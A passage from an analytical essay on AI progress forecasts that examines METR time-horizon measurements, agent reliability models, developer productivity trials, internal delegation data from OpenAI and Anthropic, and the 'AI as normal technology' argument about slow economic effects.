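Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the agent's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Using logarithms builds in the assumption that doubling the length of a task always makes it harder by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from one day to two.

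Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. The 80% horizon therefore lies 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.31 halvings below the 50% horizon:

40 hours ÷ 2^2.31 ≈ 8 hours

The same curve gives the agent's chance of success at other lengths.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
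|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 96% |
| 8 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 80 hours | 35% |
| 200 hours | 20% |

An agent that can finish a week's work 50% of the time can thus finish only a day's work 80% of the time. This result depends heavily on the slope. With a slope of 0.4, the 80% horizon would be 3.6 hours, and with a slope of 1, it would be about 15 hours.

Real agents show a similar gap. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores one possible explanation, that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each stretch of a task. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very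 short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent also cannot reach a horizon of 1,000 hours by solving 1,000 one-hour problems, because METR counts only work that nobody could easily split into independent pieces.

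An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length often gets the same result each time it repeats a particular task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Retrying a failed task is therefore less useful than a 50% success rate might suggest.

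### From 30 seconds to a working week

The 2025 paper tested models going back to GPT-2, released in 2019, and found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. The 95% confidence interval was 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon had grown at almost the same rate.

To see what had improved, Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs. In 12 of 31 failed runs, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 repeated an action that had already failed. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did so in 2 of 32, though it gave up too early in half of its failures. o1's failures came from harder tasks, since it succeeded at more of the easy ones. This suggests that part of the growth in horizons came from models learning to recover from mistakes.

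METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measurements in January 2026, with a larger set of 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR did not retest models from before 2023, but combining their old results with the new ones still gave a doubling time of about seven months.

Recent growth has been faster than that average. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Version 1.1 also showed faster recent growth than the original version. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, cites this as one reason Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

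By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year, and GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

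Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. That roughly fits the models released since 2024, but the headline figure for 2019 to 2025 was seven months. The November result therefore differs a lot from the long-run average but only a little from the pace of the previous two years.

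| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | METR |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | tdo |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

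If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about 4,800-fold since 2022, or slightly more than twelve doublings. The starting point is rough because OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3.5 models, so Kwa and colleagues tested a later one that the company advertised as equivalent. The 30-second horizon also comes from single-step tasks like the one with the shell script, which have little in common with a week-long project.

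Even so, the horizon has grown far more than earlier progress would have suggested. It rose about fifteenfold between GPT-2 and the end of 2022, a period of just under four years. A forecaster who had known those figures at the time and expected the same growth over the next four years would have predicted a horizon of seven or eight minutes by now. The actual horizon is roughly 300 times that, so errors in the early measurements are very unlikely to reverse the comparison. On this measure, forecasters who shortened their timelines in 2022 were right to expect faster progress than in the previous few years.

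The seven-month trend was also too slow. The best horizon rose from o3's 110 minutes to 40 hours in about 17 months. At the trend rate, that would have taken about 30 months, until the autumn of 2027.

### What forecasters expected for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel forecast the 80% horizon, which is more useful than the 50% horizon to anyone who wants to hand over work to AI. Most members expected it to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and according to Todd, it had done so by April. Todd's own forecast was 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October he thought it was on track. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, a 50% horizon of one 40-hour working week corresponds to an 80% horizon of 8 hours, near the top of his range.

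In 2022 Cotra brought her median date for transformative AI forward by ten years, but in 2026 she was still too cautious about agents. In January she forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Continuing the long-run trend would have given a little under 20 hours, and she raised her estimate in case the recent speed-up was real. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative. She had started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 had since more than doubled it. The November figure of about a working week is at her 80th percentile, so her forecast was low but not absurdly so. She was working at METR by this time, which suggests that knowing the data well was not enough to prevent the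 error.

At least one forecast erred the other way. The fastest-growing curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. In August of that year, when GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, a reader replying to tdo's post pointed this out and could not see how any model would close the gap in time. None did, and the best 80% horizon did not reach 3 hours until April 2026. That was a sevenfold rise in eight months, although METR changed its set of tasks in between. It would probably have been wrong to conclude in August that growth was about to settle at a much slower rate.

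### How exact the numbers are

The weakest part of the method is the human timing. In version 1.1, METR had no valid timings from ordinary attempts for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November update are estimates. Using estimates is understandable, since paying several engineers to spend a week or more on each task would be very expensive, but it makes "a working week" a much rougher figure than o3's 110 minutes.

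ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. If the human times are all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ from one another, the horizons move by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months, so even an error this large would barely affect a timeline.

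The direction of the error is unclear. Counting failed human attempts would lengthen the estimated task times and raise the horizons by 28–47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the long tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

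Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, question the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They used the results of all 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI, and fitted a flexible curve of difficulty against human time. Difficulty rises fairly steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3.

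Going from 3 minutes to 30 on METR's chart therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested their approach by fitting it to some groups of tasks and predicting results on the others. It beat the standard approach on all twelve measures of accuracy they tried, mostly because it did better on models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two approaches give nearly the same results.

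The flat stretch covers nearly four of the twelve doublings since 2022, so those four represent relatively little progress. This makes a figure like "4,800 times better" meaningless, but it doesn't undermine the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time, and once rescaled, these scores nearly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to track models' ability well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

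Their result is a bigger problem for future measurements, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks that take people weeks or months. If difficulty levels off again, a modest improvement would be enough to raise horizons from a week to several months, while a steep rise could make progress appear to stall. The November figures already extend into this range, so the 3.6-month doubling time may partly reflect which tasks METR happened to add.

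### Tasks that software can't score

Results on METR's standard tasks may exaggerate AI progress in general, because a program can check the answers, as it can for most of the benchmarks that AI passed sooner than forecast. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to verify.

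Kwa and colleagues looked for this problem in 2025. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was novel, whether resources were limited, and whether the environment changed while the agent worked. Agents did worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. This is some evidence that progress carries over to less tidy work, though even the messy tasks had answers that software could score.

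METR also tested agents on a small number of real changes to its own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for longer work, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to about two to eight hours of work by an experienced employee. METR therefore compares its horizons to what a new hire or a freelancer could do. Agents performed substantially worse when METR's researchers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

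METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, observed that agents could not reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. Yet the best agents at the time could sometimes finish programming tasks that take people several hours.

In November 2026 METR tested judgment more directly. It had models design new evaluations of AI, a job that METR's researchers do themselves, and its staff rated the designs and found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble much of research, in which people have to decide what is worth doing long before anyone can tell whether they chose well.

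Models appear to be getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated the designs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier it had considered models' designs "clearly below the bar". Apparently METR might still not use a design at that level. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who has argued against expecting a sudden transformation from AI, told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, and welcomed METR's attempt to measure it.

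Nobody can yet calculate a doubling time for judgment. The November update included only a few tasks that test it, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Judgment may be following programming a year or two behind, or it may depend on abilities that current training improves only slowly. One year's movement from clearly below a bar to slightly above it fits either explanation. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds much shorter horizons on real work inside AI companies than METR's chart would suggest, which is a reason for caution.

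### How long a horizon would amount to AGI

METR's results are strong evidence of rapid progress on software tasks with checkable answers. They support the forecasters who expected fast progress after 2022, but they can't show how much anyone should have shortened an AGI timeline, because there is no agreed horizon that would count as AGI. A horizon also applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model could have a horizon of a month in programming and a few minutes in something else.

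Even forecasters who rely on the measure change their minds about how long a horizon a given capability requires. AI Futures uses it to predict when there will be an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon this would require from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. An automated coder would still be well short of AI that matches people across most cognitive work.

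If horizons keep growing exponentially, the exact threshold matters less than these differences suggest. A one-year horizon is twelve times a one-month horizon, or about 3.6 doublings, which take 13 months at the current pace and about two years at the old one. But disagreement about whether skill at checkable software tasks carries over to the rest of cognitive work could easily separate two AGI forecasts by a decade or more.

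## How reliable agents are in real work

People who think forecasters over-reacted in 2022 often argue that an AI can't replace a worker if it fails frequently and without warning, so high test scores are poor evidence that AGI is near. A worker who finishes a week-long assignment half the time but always reports success is of little use to an employer, because somebody has to check everything, and on hard work the checking can take nearly as long as the job. How much this argument should lengthen a timeline depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer and on how useful unreliable help is.

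### A constant chance of failure

The simplest model of reliability comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. If that rate is λ, the chance of getting through a task of length *t* is

P(success) = e^(−λt)

The 50% horizon, *h*, is then ln(2)/λ. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance: an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For any other success rate *p*, the longest suitable task is

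t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

Since ln(0.99) is about −0.01005 and ln(0.5) is about −0.693, the 99% horizon is one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon. Each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten. Such a pattern may arise because long tasks consist of many steps, any of which can ruin the result, and agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents. Overall they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others, despite having one adjustable number instead of two. But he did no formal test, and the model overestimates agents' success on short tasks. It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was a quarter as long (15 minutes against 59), which is close enough given the noise, but GPT-5's was less than a fifth as long.

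Later work moved away from the constant rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes an analysis by Hamilton that used a more flexible curve:

P(success) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here *s* sets the scale and κ sets the shape. A κ of 1 gives Ord's model, and a lower κ means the failure rate appears to fall as a task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then accepted that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate.

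A falling failure rate sounds like good news, but for a given 50% horizon it makes high reliability harder to reach, because more of the failures happen on short tasks. The difference is large for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly that of the best public models:

| Required success rate | Longest task if κ = 1 | Longest task if κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |
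| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

The bottom row is an extrapolation, since METR doesn't measure 99% horizons.

The failure rate may only appear to decline because the tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent would succeed at 73% of one-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks, even though its failure rate never changes within a task. A single constant rate that gave 73% at one hour would give only 8% at eight. The overall curve flattens because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind. Zhao proves that METR's curves can't show whether the failure rate within a task is constant, falling or even rising.

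Zhao also tested an assumption behind all these models, that the early part of a long task is as easy as a short task. In four experiments on two openly available reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists in the prompt. The tasks were artificial, so the effect on real projects could be bigger or smaller. Still, an agent's record on one-hour jobs may not predict well how it performs in the first hour of a longer job.

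If agents fail at random, an employer needs someone to check every result, but if they reliably handle some tasks and reliably fail at others, a manager can learn which ones to hand over. The consistent results that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's repeated runs partly support the second explanation. That would make an agent safer to use than its average success rate suggests, but only for someone who can tell in advance which tasks it will handle.

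The reliability problem also looks smaller when measured as a delay rather than a ratio. Under Ord's model, the 99% horizon would reach the current length of the 50% horizon after about six doublings. That would take three and a half years at METR's old pace of seven months per doubling, or 22 months at the recent pace of 3.6 months. With κ at 0.6, it would take about ten doublings, or three years at the recent pace. The calculation assumes that the whole curve keeps shifting towards longer tasks without changing shape, which nobody has shown will happen at 99%.

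### Experienced developers and real projects

The best-known field experiment found that AI slowed people down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial by METR of 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs or adding features, which took about two hours each. METR randomly chose the jobs on which they could use AI and paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

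Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or completed changes, which AI can inflate without any more work getting done. Becker and colleagues fixed the jobs before the coin flip and measured how long each took. Their results are easiest to compare for a job that would take 100 minutes without AI:

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
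| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had just done the work. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which staff say how much AI helps them.

The slowdown is less surprising given how short AI models' time horizons were then. With a half-life of 59 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would complete about a quarter of two-hour tasks. The two-hour tasks in the trial were probably even harder for it, because the developers knew their code well and a newcomer would have needed much longer. The trial therefore contradicted people's impressions of AI more than METR's measurements.

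It was also a small trial in an unusual setting. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and they reported their own times. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five and against six. They warned against applying the result to other kinds of work or to later models.

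METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that AI now probably speeds developers up, but the method had become unreliable. Developers who dislike working without AI can avoid the trial or hold back the jobs where AI helps most, which biases the result against AI. Others run several agents at once, which makes it unclear how long each job took. The most careful measurement of AI's effect on programmers therefore describes tools from early 2025, and the newer study is better evidence that the effect has changed direction than of its size.

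The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, covers a wider range of work. It gives agents complete freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. At the time, the best agents could already finish some programming tasks of several hours, so skill at software clearly didn't carry over to most paid remote work. The score is more than a year old and predates most of the growth in METR's horizons, so it is better evidence about how forecasts looked in 2025 than about current agents.

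In October 2026 Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched a more recent programming benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0. It measures whether a project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, would merge an AI-written change. That is a stricter standard than passing automatic tests, because maintainers also reject code that works but is clumsy, badly documented or hard to build on. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the company's comparison. Maintainers also reject many changes written by people, so a human wouldn't be expected to score 100% either. But with a score of 49.1%, someone would still have to read every change to find the half worth merging.

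### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at the work their own staff give them. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that agents finished, without human help, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

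Success varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half*, reports that agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. An average of 46% could therefore describe an agent that is fairly dependable at one job and usually fails at another. A similar mixture of easy and hard tasks makes METR's curves difficult to interpret.

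OpenAI's earlier release, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), gives more detail on how researchers use agents. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices.

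People still supervised the agents as their activity grew. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Planning made up very little of what agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities and judged the results. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that needs help with most of the longer tasks still fits that definition, but it is far from able to replace the researcher who supervises it.

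### Do benchmarks exaggerate by a factor of a hundred?

Ramez Naam, who writes about technology, thinks figures like these discredit the forecasts built on METR's chart. He calculates that the strongest models of early September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The 80% horizons he derives from OpenAI's and Google's internal data are about 12 and 9 minutes, so the calculated figure is 133 and 177 times as long. The gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times when he compares each company's results with estimates for the same models. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

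Naam is right that the two kinds of evidence differ widely, but the largest ratios depend on his estimate of 26.7 hours, which he derived from a general capability index. METR's direct measurements in November imply an 80% horizon of roughly 8 hours for the best public models. That is about 40 times the 12-minute figure, rather than 133 times.

The choice of an 80% success rate widens the gap further. At least in its September analysis, OpenAI used an automatic classifier to judge success and estimated how long each task would take a person. Some tasks will end up in the wrong length group, which makes success seem to depend less on length than it really does. This error lowers the estimated 80% horizon a lot but barely changes the 50% horizon. If an agent succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of three-hour tasks, a logistic curve through the two points puts its 50% horizon at a little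 over two hours, about an eighteenth of a 40-hour benchmark horizon.

Much of the remaining gap may come from differences in whose time is measured. METR measures tasks by the hours an outsider needs, so a 40-hour horizon may correspond to only two to eight hours of work for an employee who knows the code. If OpenAI's estimates are based on its own researchers' time, a 50% horizon of two hours is at the low end of what we should expect from METR's chart.

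Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, which can bias the success rate in either direction. They may give agents only the jobs they expect to go well, so that the success rate overstates the agents' ability. But as agents improve, researchers hand over harder work, so the success rate can stay level while ability rises. This could explain some of the slow growth that Naam observes. Some requests may also be impossible however capable the agent is, because they contain a mistake or need access that the agent lacks. Naam discusses this objection in a later addition to his essay. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and a nearly perfect one would have no 80% horizon.

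In OpenAI's other figures, success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, which nearly triples the odds of success, from about 0.30 to 0.85. That equals roughly two or two and a half doublings of the horizon, depending on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the later figure dates from October, the horizon doubled about every three or four months, close to METR's recent pace. This is a rough calculation from two numbers, and it assumes that the mix of tasks stayed the same, but it makes pessimism about real-world growth hard to justify from OpenAI's data alone.

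The rate of growth matters more to a timeline than the size of the gap. If real work lags a benchmark by a factor of 18 and both horizons double every 3.6 months, the lag is about 15 months. Even a factor of 133 would mean a lag of only about two years. Naam's criticism would justify much longer timelines if real-work horizons were growing several times more slowly than benchmark horizons. A few months of data from companies whose staff keep changing what they delegate aren't enough to tell whether they are.

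### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence from Anthropic points to faster progress, but outsiders can check much less of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 examining the company's internal data, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

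The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a rather slow period before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look bigger than it is.

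Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the speed-up is an artefact, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called that estimate very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI.

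The largest weakness is that readers can't see most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR admitted that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The redacted evidence may make the case stronger than the public benchmarks do, but METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

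Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected much less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result and thought that people who were surprised had made a mistake beforehand.

Anthropic's own numbers are more dramatic but less useful. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. It also reports that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The 76% success rate is also much higher than OpenAI's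 25% on complex inference code and the 49.1% that another Claude model later scored on FrontierCode. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and graders differ, but they show how much a success rate depends on who defines success.

### How unreliable agents can speed up research

An agent that fails at half its tasks can still save time if its failures are cheap to spot. Let *T* be the time a person would need for a task, *p* the agent's chance of success, and *c* the time the person spends writing instructions and checking the result. If the person does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails, the expected time is

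c + (1 − p) × T

Delegating a task to an agent saves time on average when the time spent on instructions and checks is less than the agent's success rate multiplied by the time the person would need to do the task. For a three-hour task and a success rate of 46%, the limit is 83 minutes. Someone who spends 30 minutes on instructions and checks, and does the task themselves when the agent fails, would need about 2 hours 7 minutes on average, a saving of nearly 30%.

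The same formula can produce the 2025 slowdown. With two-hour jobs and a success rate of about a quarter, the limit on time spent prompting, waiting and checking falls to half an hour. If those steps took about 50 minutes, AI would make the developer about 20% slower. A moderate improvement in reliability can therefore make a harmful agent helpful, long before anyone would trust it to work alone.

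The calculation assumes that the person notices every failure. This is often realistic in AI research, where it's easy to measure whether a change to the training code makes a run faster. The objection that unreliable agents can't replace workers is much stronger where mistakes stay hidden, such as in a contract or a building design whose flaw only shows up years later.

Agents also help researchers by letting them try ideas they would otherwise have skipped. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more. Suppose each idea has a 5% chance of working. A team that can test four has a 19% chance of at least one success. If agents let the team attempt twenty but fail at half of them, it still gets ten proper tests and a 40% chance of at least one success, about double what it had before.

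Faster experiments don't lead to equally faster progress, because researchers still wait for computing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this to work backwards from METR's estimate. Better methods are only one source of capability, alongside larger training runs. If total progress doubles while computing grows as before, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

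research output = √(labour × computing)

If computing stays the same, labour must become four to nine times as productive to produce two to three times as much output. She raises this estimate to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal polls, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds the match striking, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and developers in the 2025 trial badly misjudged how much AI sped them up. Cotra's own figure also depends heavily on giving labour and computing equal weight. If labour counted for 70% of research output and computing for 30%, a 2.5-fold increase in output would require labour to be about 3.7 times as productive, instead of 6.3 times.

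METR's estimate matters for the 2022 forecasts mainly because Cotra's top reason for shortening her timeline was that AI could transform the field by automating AI research before it could do most other jobs. She had pictured AI doing most of that research, but people at Anthropic and OpenAI still choose the problems and step in to fix many of the longer tasks. If the pace of progress has roughly doubled anyway, partial automation was enough to start the process. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the measured gains are on well-specified tasks, and running experiments faster may not help much with deciding which ones are worth running.

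## Adoption, employment and economic growth

Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth, so faster research inside a few AI companies would not by itself confirm her forecast. Data on adoption, jobs and output are direct evidence about forecasts like hers, but only indirect evidence about the Metaculus questions and the researcher surveys, which concern what a machine can do. Firms may take years to adopt a capable system. Weak economic effects still count a little against any claim that human-level AI has arrived, because employers would have good reason to buy a cheap substitute for their staff if one existed.

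Four years after ChatGPT, AI companies' revenue has outrun most forecasts, while US employment and growth show no large effect.

### Why the effects might be slow

The best-known explanation is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI normal in the way that electricity and the internet are normal, meaning that its effects could be enormous but would take decades to spread.

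They divide progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Developers turn it into products, such as a code editor with built-in AI. People and firms then start to use the products. Eventually, organisations rearrange their work to get the full benefit, and laws and habits change too. A breakthrough at the first stage can be sudden, but it doesn't remove the limits on how fast the later stages can happen.

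Safety requirements can slow the adoption of AI. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to make each version safe enough for the road before it could collect the data for the next. Adoption can also be slow because much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten. An AI may therefore have to learn on the job in each firm separately, and privacy rules can stop firms from pooling what it learns.

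Reorganisation can take the longest. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

The essay also criticises AI forecasting. One Metaculus question defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and forecasters gave a 95% chance of reaching it by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a result would be very weak evidence of whether AI can replace professional workers.

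None of this requires AI progress to stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people who had adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it. They found the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario "eerily accurate" but thought its predictions about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025.

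They still hold this position. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework is right unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of social change.

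### How many firms use AI, and for how much of their work

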